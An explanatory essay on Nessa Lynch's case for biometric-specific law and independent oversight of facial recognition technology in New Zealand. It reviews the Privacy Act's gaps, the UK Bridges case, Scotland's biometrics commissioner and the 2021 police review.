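# Nessa Lynch's case for biometric-specific law and independent oversight in New Zealand

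## Why the 2020 report found the Privacy Act insufficient

The legal scholar Nessa Lynch has argued since 2020 that New Zealand's privacy law does not adequately control facial recognition technology (FRT), software that measures a face and compares the measurements with stored ones or infers traits from them. New Zealand has no statute specifically about FRT. The main law that applies is the Privacy Act 2020, which covers all personal information. Lynch and several co-authors argued that this general law is not enough for biometric information, meaning information about physical or behavioural characteristics (such as a face, fingerprint, voice or gait) that can identify a person. They called for special rules and an independent overseer.

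Lynch came to the subject from criminal justice. She taught law at Victoria University of Wellington from 2008 to 2022, led a three-year study of how police collect and keep suspects' DNA, and in 2020 sat on the government's Data Ethics Advisory Group, which advises public agencies on how they use data. University College Cork's profile page *Nessa Lynch* also lists a senior post at New Zealand Police from 2022 to 2024. She joined the university in February 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *FRT expert joins UCC School of Law* (2024), and now holds a chair there.

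*Facial Recognition Technology in New Zealand* (Lynch, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) was the first full statement of the case. Lynch wrote it with Liz Campbell, a criminal lawyer at Monash University; Joe Purshouse, who then taught criminal law at the University of East Anglia; and Marcin Betkier, a privacy lawyer at Wellington who had spent fifteen years in the technology industry. The New Zealand Law Foundation paid for the work. The four reviewed the literature, examined how agencies were using FRT, interviewed officials and others, and tested their ideas at an October 2019 workshop with people from the police, the Law Commission and the Privacy Commissioner's office. Much of their information about police systems came from official information requests, some of them made by journalists. Their legal analysis draws on documents and rests more on what the law would permit than on harm already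 recorded in New Zealand.

### How the technology works

An FRT system starts with an image from a live camera, stored footage or a photograph. The software finds the faces in it, then scales, rotates and aligns each one so that it can compare faces shot from different angles. It extracts features particular to each person and stores them as a template. It then compares the template with others and, if two are close enough, signals a match, often to a human operator who decides what to do next. Someone then deletes the images and templates, keeps them, reuses them or passes them on. Lynch and colleagues point out that the hardest legal questions may be about where the images came from and who can access them later, rather than about the comparison itself.

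The technology has three main uses. Verification compares one face with one stored image to check that a person is who they claim to be, as an airport eGate does with a passport photograph. Identification compares one face with many to find out who a person is. Police, for example, might compare faces from street cameras with a watchlist, a stored set of faces they are looking for. Categorisation infers characteristics such as age, ethnicity or mood, sometimes without identifying the person. Birdsey (2021) reported in *Facial recognition technology*, a guide for the consumer group Consumer NZ, that the supermarket owner Foodstuffs was using FRT in some of New Zealand's North Island stores to prevent crime.

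A face also differs from the biometrics that police have used for longer. Officers usually need a person to be present and aware to take a fingerprint or DNA swab, but a camera can capture a face from across the street. People cannot easily change their faces or, in most settings, hide them in public. Matches can also be wrong, and more often for some groups than others. In 2019, tests of 189 algorithms by the US standards institute NIST found high rates of false matches for African-American women in one-to-many searches. Lynch and colleagues feared that software trained on overseas faces would perform badly on Māori, who are already over-represented in New Zealand's criminal justice system.

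### How the Privacy Act works

The report came out shortly before the Privacy Act 2020 replaced the Privacy Act 1993 on 1 December 2020. Digital.govt.nz's *Domestic legislation* lists notifiable privacy breaches, new criminal offences and compliance notices among the changes. The Privacy Commissioner, the independent official who administers the Act, can issue these notices to an agency. The basic model stayed the same, so the authors mostly treated the two Acts as one.

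New Zealand Legislation's *Privacy Act 2020* (2020) centres on the information privacy principles (IPPs) in section 22, which numbered thirteen when the Act took effect and have numbered fourteen since May 2026. They govern how companies and public bodies collect, store, use and disclose personal information, and how people can access and correct it. Few of the principles forbid anything outright, and most set a standard, such as "necessary", "fair" or "reasonable in the circumstances", that the agency is the first to apply. An agency generally does not need consent. Under IPP 2 it should collect information from the person concerned, and under IPP 3 it should tell that person what it is doing, but neither principle lets the person refuse or later withdraw. The authors concede that consent often means little because people do not read privacy policies, but they still regard it as the best-known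 legal tool for giving individuals a say.

Someone who thinks an agency has broken an IPP complains to the agency, then to the Commissioner, and then to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. Under section 31, the only IPP right a court will enforce is a person's right of access to information that a public agency holds about them.

Section 32 of the Act lets the Commissioner issue a code of practice that makes the IPPs stricter or looser for a class of information, agency or activity, or that spells out how agencies must comply. The Commissioner must publish a draft and consider submissions, and the House of Representatives can disallow the code. Once a code is in force, breaching it counts as breaching an IPP. In 2020 there were codes for health information and credit reporting but none for biometrics, although the Law Commission, the state's law reform body, had recommended in 2011 that the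 Commissioner consider one.

### The argument

An agency may deploy FRT if it complies with the IPPs, and Lynch and colleagues concluded that none of these principles was "critical from the perspective of the implementation of FRT". The principle on unique identifiers, now IPP 13, would seriously limit FRT if a face template counted as a unique identifier, because an agency generally may not give a person an identifier that it knows another agency has already assigned to them. Lynch and colleagues thought this reading unlikely because a template belongs to the person, like a fingerprint, and nobody "assigns" it.

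The Privacy Act is doing its job when it lets travellers use an eGate. The 2020 report's case that the Act is insufficient starts with its single level of protection, which applies the same rules to a face template as to a mailing address. A template can link someone filmed at a protest or entering a sex shop to an existing online profile, and that person cannot replace their face afterwards. New Zealand already had biometric-specific rules in the Immigration Act 2009, which sets out when officials may collect biometric information and how they may use it in decisions.

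The Act also lets an agency depart from IPPs 2, 3, 10 and 11 where it believes on reasonable grounds that this is necessary to avoid prejudice to the maintenance of the law, which includes preventing, detecting and investigating offences. This exception is sensible for a detective making one enquiry, but for a technology whose most intrusive uses are in policing, it loosens the rules where the authors thought the danger was greatest.

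The Act does not require agencies to carry out a privacy impact assessment (PIA), a structured study of a system's effects on privacy, done before the system is used. Agencies did carry them out, but Lynch and colleagues found that some assessments focused on the risks to the agency instead of the public, and others did not properly describe where the information would go. The Department of Internal Affairs said it had no PIA for its new passport system because the system was replacing an old one. In early 2020 a police unit tested Clearview AI, a service that searches billions of photographs taken from the web, by uploading images of suspects without consulting the Privacy Commissioner. A later police review recorded advice that a PIA would be necessary if police wanted to use the software in continuing investigations.

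Without a duty to look ahead, the law mostly responds to harm after it has occurred. In many cases, a complainant must show that a breach had an adverse consequence before they can take action over it, and the Tribunal considers the harm when setting damages. Compliance notices are a partial exception, since the Commissioner can issue them for a breach of the Act or a code. But a notice still requires a breach, and on the authors' reading a careful agency could use FRT without committing one.

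Some police access to photographs is also outside the Commissioner's statutory oversight. Under the Act's scheme for exchanging identity information, police can consult passport and driver licence photographs for listed purposes, such as verifying the identity of someone in custody. Parliament widened this access in 2017, after the offender Philip Smith obtained a passport and fled the country. Only the police check that each search fits a listed purpose. The authors cite a figure from the police annual report of more than 250,000 queries in under a year. Police therefore use the exchange routinely, but the authors acknowledge that not every query would have involved a facial image.

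The courts are the last safeguard, but the New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990 contains no general right to privacy, and judges cannot use it to strike down a statute. The Act does protect people against unreasonable search, but in *R v Alsford* (2017) a Supreme Court majority held that a breach of the privacy principles may have no bearing on whether a search was unreasonable. Lynch and colleagues expected judges to consider FRT mainly when a defendant objected to evidence, which does little for a passer-by whom the police scan but never charge.

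### Europe's rules and the Bridges case

The 2020 report compared the Privacy Act with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Unlike the Privacy Act, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely unless an exception applies. For a company running live FRT (identifying people in real time as they pass a camera), that exception is in most cases explicit consent. The company must get consent before it scans a face, offer another way to use the service, and let people withdraw their consent. One workable design scans a face only after the person presses a button. Article 35 also requires an impact assessment where the risk is high.

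The contrast is real but easy to overstate. Member states can vary the rule, and the Netherlands relaxed it for authentication and security. Police work falls under a separate instrument, the Law Enforcement Directive, which does not require consent. European law therefore still permits police to identify people with FRT if they show that the processing is strictly necessary, has proper safeguards and, in general, is authorised by law.

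A Welsh case showed how far such rules protect an individual. South Wales Police scanned a Cardiff man, Mr Bridges, twice with live FRT, once on a city street and once at a protest outside a defence exhibition. The system compared each passing face with a watchlist and deleted the data at once if nothing matched. Bridges sued under human rights, data protection and equality legislation. In 2019 the Divisional Court ruled against him on every ground. It held that the police could act under their ordinary common-law powers, partly because the cameras involved no physical intrusion. The authors thought the distinction between physical and non-physical intrusion too blunt, since an unnoticed scan may intrude more than taking a fingerprint.

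In August 2020 the Court of Appeal reversed much of the decision. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to deploy the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law". The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient, and the police had never satisfied themselves that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. But the court also found the use proportionate and did not require a new statute. Lynch and colleagues called the result a pyrrhic victory, because the police could fix most of the defects by writing better policies.

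Lynch (2020), in *Facial recognition technology is here. New Zealand’s law is nowhere near ready*, observed that Bridges had relied on statutes with no direct equivalent in New Zealand. The report went further and declared a similar judicial review impossible there. That seems too strong on the report's own materials, and "much harder" is a fairer description. The report describes *Baigent's Case* (1994), in which the Court of Appeal held that an innocent householder could seek damages for an unreasonable police search, and argues that live FRT is probably a "search" because it does what the naked eye cannot. Together those points give a passer-by at least an arguable claim, though it would be unlikely to succeed. In *Lorigan v R* (2012) the Court of Appeal treated filming with a night-vision camera as a search but found it reasonable, because the camera watched a public road and no law prohibited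 the filming.

### A council adds FRT to its street cameras

Suppose a council already films its main street and wants to add FRT to identify twenty people it has banned from its library and pools after assaults on staff. This was plausible in 2020 because councils could opt in to a ten-year facial recognition contract that the Department of Internal Affairs had signed in 2018.

Under IPP 1, the council needs a lawful purpose connected with one of its functions, and the collection must be necessary for that purpose. Protecting staff easily meets the first requirement. Necessity is harder to show, because the system has to take a template from everyone on the street to find twenty people, and a camera at the library door would take far fewer templates. IPP 1 has no list of exceptions, so its requirements do restrain the council. But the council defines the purpose and first judges what is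 necessary for it, and no one has to approve that judgement in advance.

IPP 3 requires the council to take reasonable steps to tell people that it is collecting their information, why, and who will receive it. Signs at each end of the street would probably be enough. The council might claim an exception because signs would tip off the people it wants to find, but this argument is weak here because a warning that keeps them away serves the council's purpose. The police would have a better claim if they were hunting a fugitive. When the report came out, IPP 3 covered only information that an agency collects from the person concerned. Since 1 May 2026, a newer principle, IPP 3A, has extended the duty to information from other sources, such as a watchlist photograph that the police supply, with a similar exception for law enforcement.

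The council's most serious difficulty is IPP 4, which requires it to collect information by lawful and fair means that do not intrude unreasonably on people's affairs. The council must take particular care where children are involved, and schoolchildren use the main street. This principle has no list of exceptions either. Lynch and colleagues mention it only in passing, which weakens their case, because a firm Commissioner could use it against this scheme. They would presumably answer that "unreasonable" is an open standard, and that the council would learn what it meant only after someone complained, when the cameras were already running.

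IPP 10 matters if the council also runs the software over old footage. The council may not use information for a new purpose unless an exception applies, such as when the new purpose is directly related to the original. If the council installed the cameras to manage traffic, looking for banned library users is a new purpose. If its policy gave the purpose as "public safety", it has a good argument that the purpose hasn't changed. It could also try the law-enforcement exception, but it would need reasonable grounds to believe that the search was necessary, and keeping someone out of a swimming pool is quite different from investigating an offence.

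Then the police ask for the match records. IPP 11 bars disclosure unless an exception applies, and one probably does if an officer is investigating a particular assault. A standing feed of every match would be much harder to justify as necessary. The council decides which kind of request it has received, and no judge has to approve the disclosure.

The council could make a respectable case for going ahead if it kept the purpose narrow, put up clear signs and somewhat limited sharing. It would not need consent, a privacy impact assessment or outside permission.

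### What a code could fix

Of the gaps in the Privacy Act, the single level of protection is the easiest to repair, because section 32 allows the Commissioner to set stricter standards for a class of information. Lynch and colleagues called a code the "natural way" to deal with the added risk. A code could also narrow the exceptions for biometric information and make assessments compulsory, so that some scrutiny happens before the cameras go on. However, the express power in section 32 to control comparisons of personal information, such as face matches, covers only private agencies. A code for a council or the police would have to regulate face matching through the principles on collection, use and disclosure.

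There are other gaps that a code cannot close. Under section 24, an action that another law authorises does not breach the principles on collection or use, and statutes similarly override the principle on disclosure, so a code built on the IPPs could not block access that Parliament has granted. The Act itself provides for the police exchange of passport and licence photographs, and section 31 of the Act keeps most privacy complaints out of court. A code creates new ways to breach an IPP, but the complainant still goes to the Commissioner and the Tribunal.

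The authors therefore asked for both a code and new legislation. In 2021 the Privacy Commissioner took the view that the Act was sufficient. That was a plausible reply about shops and councils, where the IPPs apply in full and a code could tighten them, but much less so about the police databases, which only Parliament could bring under outside oversight.

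## What the 2020 report proposed

In 2020 Lynch and colleagues made fifteen recommendations, eight on facial recognition technology (FRT) in general and seven on policing. Together, these would have Parliament strengthen privacy law for biometric information, the Privacy Commissioner write more detailed rules in a code of practice, and an independent Biometrics Commissioner oversee state agencies. The police, whose use of FRT worried the authors most, would face further limits. Some proposals are much firmer than others. The authors had a "strong view" that police should be under a formal moratorium on live FRT, but recommended only "consideration" of a police statute and a Biometrics Commissioner.

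### The scale of risk

The authors wanted the strictest controls on the riskiest uses. They drew up more than twenty risk factors, based on Canadian and Australian guidance for privacy impact assessments. These include how many people a system affects, how much those people know about it, and whether the agency might later use the data for something else. They then described three levels of risk.

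In a lower-risk use, people opt in, understand what the system will store and compare, and can get the same service another way. The system compares one image with one other, deletes the data straight afterwards, and is used for something minor, such as getting people through a queue faster. Risk rises to medium when one agency collects the images and another searches them, or when people in practice have to accept facial recognition because they need a passport or driver licence. Relying on a private supplier also raises the risk to medium, though a transparent contract can reduce it.

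Under the 2020 proposal, a use is high-risk if the state makes it a condition of receiving public services, or if a match could have grave consequences, such as a criminal conviction or the loss of a benefit. Systems that scan crowds, track individuals, infer mood or act without a human decision-maker are also high-risk, as are systems that affect Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should have authority over data about Māori.

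The scale has no rule for combining these attributes. An airport eGate makes a one-to-one comparison, which points to lower risk, but it relies on a passport photograph that travellers had little choice about providing. A regulator would have to decide which attribute counts for more. The council's proposal to scan its main street for banned library users is easier to classify. It is high-risk because the cameras would recognise people from a distance and in large numbers.

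### Changes to the general law

Lynch and colleagues wanted Parliament to create a special category for biometric information and suggested borrowing the definition in the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner Act 2020. That Act covers information about someone's physical, biological, physiological or behavioural characteristics if it could establish their identity, alone or together with other information.

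The definition is broad because it depends on what the information could do, regardless of how the holder uses it, so it can include an ordinary photograph. That causes little trouble in Scotland, where the Act applies only to policing bodies, but in New Zealand's Privacy Act the same words could cover a school's class photographs. The GDPR avoids the problem by applying its special rule only to processing that aims to identify a person uniquely, but this leaves out some software that infers mood without identifying anyone. The authors did not discuss the choice between these approaches. They also said little about what the special category would require, beyond "more protective procedures" and better security.

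The report proposed three new rights for individuals, aimed mainly at the private sector. People could object to an agency's use of their information, have it erased, or move it to another organisation (portability). The Privacy Commissioner and the Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, had unsuccessfully asked for more individual control while Parliament was considering the 2020 Act. Erasure is probably the most useful of the three for FRT, because it could remove a face template before anyone misused it. Portability would help very little, because few shoppers want to move their face template to another supermarket. People can use the right to object only if they know about the camera.

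The most developed proposal in this layer is a legal duty to carry out PIAs, at least for high-risk systems. The Immigration Act 2009 provided a precedent. Under the proposal, an agency would have five goals:

1. Describe the project and where the information will go.
2. Identify the effects on personal privacy and on society's related interests.
3. Examine ways to reduce the harmful effects.
4. Show that the project is necessary for a legitimate purpose and that its intrusion is proportionate to that purpose.
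5. Show that it has considered privacy in the design, minimised the information it collects where appropriate, and used privacy-enhancing technology.

The fourth goal is the most demanding, because an agency could meet the others and still build a system it should not. Assessors would also have to consider discrimination, protest and free expression, as well as the information privacy principles. Agencies could no longer use the replacement or upgrade of an old system as an excuse to skip the assessment, as had happened with the passport system.

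The authors wanted each privacy impact assessment to involve assessors who did not take instructions from the agency, consultation with affected groups, and publication of at least a summary. They were more cautious about involving the Privacy Commissioner early, since the Commissioner might later have to investigate a complaint about the same system. The agency would inform the Commissioner once it had finished the assessment, and the Commissioner could then issue a compliance notice for any breach. The agency would have to justify its plan in public, but no one would have a general power to veto it.

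### Binding rules in place of voluntary ones

The Privacy Commissioner could issue a section 32 code without waiting for Parliament. Lynch and colleagues called this "a parallel or preliminary exercise" to creating a Biometrics Commissioner, and the Privacy Commissioner issued such a code in 2025. In 2011 the Law Commission had suggested basing a code on the Australian Biometrics Institute's privacy code, but that code was voluntary and ended in 2012 because few organisations had subscribed.

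The authors saw a similar weakness in New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a voluntary set of principles that government agencies could sign from July 2020. Police and the ministry responsible for immigration both signed it. Agencies that sign commit to being transparent about their algorithms, working in partnership with Māori, considering the people affected, understanding the limits of their data, and protecting privacy and human rights. The Charter covers face-matching software, but it has no penalty for agencies that break their commitments and no remedy for a person who thinks an FRT system has violated their rights.

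The authors considered several ways to strengthen the Charter. The Data Ethics Advisory Group, which included Lynch, could supervise it, or agencies could report on their compliance every year. Officials could assess new policies against the Charter. The Biometrics Commissioner might also hear complaints from individuals. These measures would cost money, as the authors acknowledged for annual reporting. Only the complaints procedure would directly help someone who had suffered harm.

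Agencies would also have to be open about where they used FRT, their error rates and their agreements to share images.

### The Biometrics Commissioner

Codes and privacy impact assessments (PIAs) mostly leave an agency in charge of its own compliance. The proposed Biometrics Commissioner would oversee how state agencies collect, keep, use and destroy biometric information. Lynch and colleagues suggested that the Commissioner could check that police delete photographs when the law requires it, and oversee which images police keep and when they can compare them. The Commissioner could also write detailed guidance on PIAs. Companies would remain the Privacy Commissioner's responsibility.

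The model was Scotland, whose commissioner reviews the law and practice on police biometrics, promotes public understanding, and prepares a code of practice that policing bodies must follow. The commissioner can order a policing body to fix a breach and can report the body to Scotland's Court of Session if it refuses. The 2020 report describes the code as already established, but the first one took effect only in November 2022, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Business Plan 2026/27*.

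In a 2018 paper on DNA, New Zealand's Law Commission raised the similar idea of a regulator that might cover all forensic science, all state use of biometrics, or any new police technology for public surveillance. Its final report, in 2020, was narrower. As the University of Auckland's *Putting the genie back in the bottle* (2021) explains, the 193 recommendations combined rules on DNA with new oversight procedures. On other biometrics, the Commission asked the government only to consider whether existing oversight was adequate.

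In *Government Response to Te Aka Matua o te Ture* (2021), the Minister of Justice asked Cabinet to agree to a new DNA statute and an independent oversight body, but set no timetable. The minister noted that other biometrics had been outside the scope of the Law Commission's review. Lynch and colleagues thought the DNA body could cover other biometrics too, which would avoid creating two small regulators for overlapping police databases. Another option was to house the role in the Privacy Commissioner's office or make it part of the Commissioner's job.

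The Commissioner might also oversee Māori data sovereignty and the Crown's partnership with Māori under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between them. Some commentators regard a facial image as part of a person's *whakapapa*, or genealogy, which belongs to a family as well as an individual. A traditional facial tattoo can reveal more about a person than an ordinary photograph. The authors called for consultation with Māori scholars and communities, but they did not propose specific powers for the Commissioner in this area or say how Māori would share in decisions. Their plan for a group with Māori members to oversee the police image database is more concrete.

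### Limits on police use

Police told the public that they had no plans to use live FRT, although they had just bought a system capable of it. Lynch and colleagues pointed out that no law or official policy prevented this, so new police leaders could decide to use it. They therefore asked for a formal moratorium. Police later adopted a policy that in effect bars live FRT, as Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use* describes. Lynch and colleagues also wanted the government to consider a statute on how police collect, keep and compare biometrics, and a legal framework for facial images across agencies.

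A moratorium on live cameras would not affect the photographs police already held. Police documents from October 2020 show about 1.85 million images of 800,000 people, with 50,000 more expected each year. Police could keep these images after a conviction, a diversion (an alternative to prosecution) or certain other outcomes. By comparison, the DNA databank held profiles of just over 200,000 people, according to the Office of the Minister of Justice. Unlike the photographs, DNA had its own statute, though it was outdated. Police had to destroy a suspect's photograph after an acquittal or a decision not to charge, but no independent body checked that they did.

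The system also contained over 250,000 images of firearms licence holders. Police planned to compare pictures of suspects with these as well as with photographs of known offenders. But licence holders had supplied their photographs for a regulatory purpose, and police had told them in the privacy statement that the images would be used for the purposes of the Arms Act 1983. Lynch and her co-authors accepted searches to catch a banned person applying under another name, but objected to general searching and asked police to review whether these images belonged alongside those of convicted people. They raised similar questions about children's photographs and indefinite retention, and wanted police to publish the ethnicity of the people in the database, as happens with DNA.

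Before comparing stored images, an officer would need a reasonable suspicion or something close to it. An officer with footage of a robbery could search for the robber's face, but could not identify everyone in a picture of a protest just to see who was there. This threshold limits why an officer can search, but not whose photographs the software searches. A licence holder could still appear as a possible match for the robber, so the report's review of the database matters as well.

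Lynch and her co-authors wanted similar limits on the use of other agencies' photographs. They said police should not run general searches of the passport or driver licence databases, which cover most adults. Customs showed that a narrower approach was possible. In its 2019 reporting year, it used Department of Corrections information 362 times, each time after an alert about a particular traveller.

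Once the moratorium ended, any state use of FRT in public places would have to concern serious crime, be limited to specific locations, be based on reasonable suspicion, and have independent oversight or authorisation. The council's library scheme would probably fail the serious-crime condition unless the assaults on staff were very serious. Elsewhere in the report, the authors would also allow FRT for "significant risks to public safety", a looser test that could cover the search for a missing child.

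A reasonable suspicion requirement is an awkward fit for live FRT. Police may suspect everyone on a watchlist, but the camera also measures the faces of thousands of passers-by whom nobody suspects. The requirement can only limit who is on the watchlist, so everyone else's protection depends on where the operation takes place and who authorises it. The authors did not say whether a judge, the Biometrics Commissioner or someone else should give that authorisation.

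### The Scottish commissioner's record

Brian Plastow became Scotland's first biometrics commissioner in April 2021. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Outcomes Report 2021-25* (2026) lists five reviews and eighteen recommendations, all of which the policing bodies accepted. Police Scotland now gives people in custody a leaflet about their biometric data and publishes quarterly figures on what it collects. Under a new policy, it usually takes children's biometrics only after arrests for violent or sexual offences. The number of children whose biometrics were taken fell from 2,003 to 1,851 in a year, though the commissioner does not show how much of the fall resulted from the policy. In his *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25*, Plastow also recommended an end to keeping convicted people's data indefinitely without periodic review, a practice Lynch and colleagues had questioned in New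 Zealand.

The enforcement record is harder to interpret. Plastow's office issued no compliance notices and upheld none of the six complaints it received. The office treats this as confirmation that the police used biometrics lawfully and ethically. That reading is generous, because its first round of compliance assessments relied on the policing bodies' self-assessments, which the office then validated, and few people know enough about a database search to complain about it.

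William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner for England and Wales, sits on Plastow's advisory board. In his *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner review of functions consultation response* (2026), he praised the code and the reviews. But he thought Plastow's office was too small for effective oversight and saw a case for regular inspections. He also worried that the office's duty to "support and promote" good biometric practice could bring it too close to the police.

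The office's work partly supports that worry. It borrowed a senior police officer as its director in 2024, and later a fingerprint examiner from another body it oversees. It has also sometimes pressed the police to collect more biometric data. Jacques (2026), in *Police Scotland 'failing to take fingerprints of thousands of people arrested'*, reported on a joint review that treated the missing fingerprints as a failure. This may be sound advice on effective policing, but Lynch and colleagues wanted a commissioner mainly to restrain the state.

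Scotland has not settled the rules for live FRT either. O'Sullivan (2026) reported in *Scotland's biometrics commissioner renews call for legislation* that Police Scotland had not used it by September 2026. Ministers had said that the chief constable would decide on deployment under the existing code. Plastow wanted the police to have access to the technology in future but, after five years of specialist oversight, still argued that something so intrusive needed primary legislation.

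Another limit has been the commissioner's remit, which covers Police Scotland and two related bodies but not prisons or UK-wide forces operating in Scotland. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Biometrics Commissioner* (2026) records only 14 responses to a consultation on the office, and most respondents wanted it to cover more bodies. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Extending biometrics oversight to prisons in Scotland would strengthen security, says Commissioner* that ministers agreed in November 2026 to examine an extension to prisons and to seek the UK government's consent to include the UK-wide forces.

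### Does New Zealand need a separate commissioner?

Much of the 2020 design could be carried out without a new commissioner. A code could impose the stricter rules and require privacy impact assessments. Police could, on their own authority, adopt the moratorium, set a threshold for searches and separate the firearms images, although they could reverse these steps just as easily. Only Parliament could create enforceable rights that go beyond the privacy principles, narrow police access to passport and licence photographs, or give an outside official power to inspect police databases.

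Lynch and colleagues did not estimate what a commissioner would cost. Scotland's commissioner is cheap, with a core budget of £562,000 for 2026/27 and a permanent team of four, including the commissioner. The office saves money by sharing premises and back-office services with other public watchdogs. But New Zealand's commissioner would cover all state agencies, including customs, immigration and prisons, so a team of that size would probably struggle. It would also have to divide its work with the Privacy Commissioner and perhaps a DNA regulator. England and Wales are moving towards fewer offices. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed plans for a single oversight body that could simplify a "cluttered regulatory landscape".

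The case for independent inspection is strong, especially for a police database of 800,000 people, but the case for a separate office is weaker. A specialist unit under the Privacy Commissioner could do most of that office's work and would already have an enforceable code to apply. The unit would need some separation from the staff who investigate complaints, for the same reason Lynch and her co-authors hesitated to involve the Privacy Commissioner in early privacy impact assessments. Parliament would also need to give it inspection powers.

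## The police review and the firmer call for a statute, 2021 to 2024

While Lynch and colleagues were finishing the 2020 report, New Zealand Police were writing their own rules. Police had tested Clearview AI earlier that year. According to Lynch and Chen (2021) in *Facial Recognition Technology: Considerations for Use in Policing*, police judged the software too inaccurate to be useful, probably because Clearview had collected too few New Zealand faces. The public learned of the test only through official information requests.

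Clearview offered free trials to four Australian police forces at about the same time. As Lynch and Campbell (2024) recount in *Principled Regulation of Facial Recognition Technology*, a regulator outside the police, Australia's information commissioner, found that Clearview had breached privacy law and ordered it to destroy the images it had taken from the web. The commissioner then found that the federal police had failed to meet their own privacy obligations.

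New Zealand police corrected their own practice in September 2020 by issuing a policy, later revised as *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2024), that sets out the steps staff must take before they test a new tool or add a function to an old one. The rule on added functions matters because facial recognition often arrives as an upgrade to software that police already own. Staff must consult senior managers even when a company offers them something to try. Lynch and Campbell noted that the guidelines dealt with privacy but did not mention freedom from discrimination, free expression or peaceful protest.

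### The Lynch and Chen review

Police also commissioned an outside review from Lynch and Andrew Chen, a University of Auckland researcher who specialised in computer vision and the ethics of digital technology. They had six months, according to the police web page on facial recognition, to establish how police used and planned to use FRT and to advise which uses were safe and appropriate. Their terms of reference also included "discussing and dispelling myths around nationwide live surveillance", which was odd because they had not yet established whether such surveillance existed.

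Lynch and Chen had full access to the relevant staff and documents. They interviewed people from twelve parts of the police, including investigators, lawyers and the privacy team, and met two companies that connect police to community and private cameras. Interviewees could check what the draft said about their own area. The reviewers did not fully examine how police collect and keep facial images, and they did not test any software, so their findings depend heavily on what police told and showed them.

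Lynch and Chen concluded that current and imminent uses were limited and relatively low-risk. Officers could unlock their phones with Face ID. Police were about to add face matching to their main image database, but only a few trained specialists could run searches. A third tool, BriefCam, could find a known person in recorded footage, so officers did not have to watch hundreds of hours of video. Lynch and Chen found that police could use BriefCam's facial recognition and had done so a little, although Taylor Fry, a consultancy that had listed the force's algorithms, had reported that police were not using it.

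The reviewers found no evidence that police were using or formally planning live FRT. They called it the highest-risk use of the technology, partly because officers may have to act on a match within seconds. But their risk scale treats it inconsistently. They added a fourth level, "unacceptable", to the three in the 2020 report, and it covers systems that recognise people from a distance. Yet they rated "isolated" live FRT, which police switch on at one place and time, as medium-risk. Police could therefore cite the review either to justify a short live operation or to rule one out.

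The 2020 report had proposed limiting FRT in public places to serious crime. Lynch and Chen saw a problem with this, because a person planning a terrorist attack may so far have committed only a minor firearms offence. A limit based on the offence could therefore exclude the case that people most often use to justify live FRT.

They also found little peer-reviewed research on whether FRT helps police achieve their aims. Most success stories were anecdotes in which it was unclear whether officers had other leads. Evaluations of British trials had reported inaccuracy and false matches.

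Lynch and Chen found no accuracy studies at all for Māori or Pacific faces. They shared the 2020 report's concern about errors for Māori and extended it to Pacific people. The nearest local evidence came from a government identity service, which in 2019 had more often failed to match people with medium skin tones to their own photographs. That differs from the error people fear most in policing, where the software matches an innocent person to a suspect. The reviewers were also concerned that Māori, who were about 16% of the population but 38% of the people police took action against, would probably be over-represented in any database the software searched. One person told them that the software might confuse sisters who wore the same *moko kauae*, a traditional chin tattoo.

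### What police accepted

In *Police release findings from independent expert review of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), New Zealand Police accepted all ten recommendations.

| Lynch and Chen's recommendation | What police undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Continue the pause on live FRT | Not deploy it, and consult the public before any change |
| 2. Review how police collect and keep facial images | Write rules for images used in FRT, including those from open online sources |
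| 3. Strengthen ethical checks on new technology | Make one person accountable for FRT and require approval for new uses |
| 4. Oversee systems after deployment | Audit them and prevent gradual expansion |
| 5. Uphold the Treaty of Waitangi in partnership with Māori | Design policy with Māori academics and communities, and consider joint research on FRT's weaknesses |
| 6. Be transparent | Publish capabilities and privacy impact assessments, and explain when people may be subject to FRT |
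| 7. Publish a policy on surveillance in public places | Explain when officers may capture an image and when they need a warrant |
| 8. Set rules for using other organisations' systems | Apply, in principle, the same rules as for police systems |
| 9. Build a culture of ethical data use | Improve staff understanding of data ethics and bias |
| 10. Watch for new technologies | Keep a list of significant ones to monitor |

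Police promised less on live FRT than Lynch and Chen had recommended. The reviewers wanted the pause to last until police had a strictly necessary purpose, had considered less intrusive alternatives, and had created a way for victims of errors to seek redress, among other conditions. They warned that police might never meet all the conditions at once. Police committed to consulting communities and to waiting until they "fully understood" the security, privacy, legal and ethical impact, but this left them free to accept that impact once they understood it.

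Police began searching their upgraded image database in March 2022. They told RNZ (2024), the public broadcaster, that by early September 2024 they had run 89 retrospective searches on it and no live ones. They published their first policy on facial recognition, *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)* (2024), in August 2024, more than two years after the searches started.

The 2024 policy allows trained staff to search recorded images after a significant delay, for a lawful policing purpose. Police conclude in the policy that the risks of live FRT outweigh the benefits in New Zealand, and they say they do not use the live FRT built into other organisations' cameras. However, an officer of superintendent rank or above can authorise a one-off live use in "rare and extreme circumstances" where someone's life is at immediate risk. No one outside the police has to approve that decision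 or review it afterwards. Police also acknowledge in the policy that there may be covert uses they cannot disclose.

An internal committee oversees the policy, and the manager of each tool arranges periodic audits. Police also have an expert panel on emergent technologies, whose members know about technology, governance, criminal law and the Māori world. The panel provides advice and oversight on ethics and policy, but police run the approval process.

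RNZ's *NZ Police finally has facial recognition policy* (2024) pointed out that the policy had no external oversight, no serious-crime threshold and no mention of Māori or the Treaty. Police replied that they had consulted Māori members of the expert panel and kept the Privacy Commissioner informed.

### The argument for a statute

Lynch and Chen addressed their recommendations to police and did not ask for a statute, but their legal analysis points towards one. New Zealand courts have generally let police do anything a private citizen may lawfully do, unless a law forbids it. In *Hamed v R* (2011), a Supreme Court case about covert filming, Chief Justice Elias disagreed with the majority and said that officials need positive legal authority to act. Lynch and Chen preferred her view, under which police could not use a new surveillance tool until the law authorised it.

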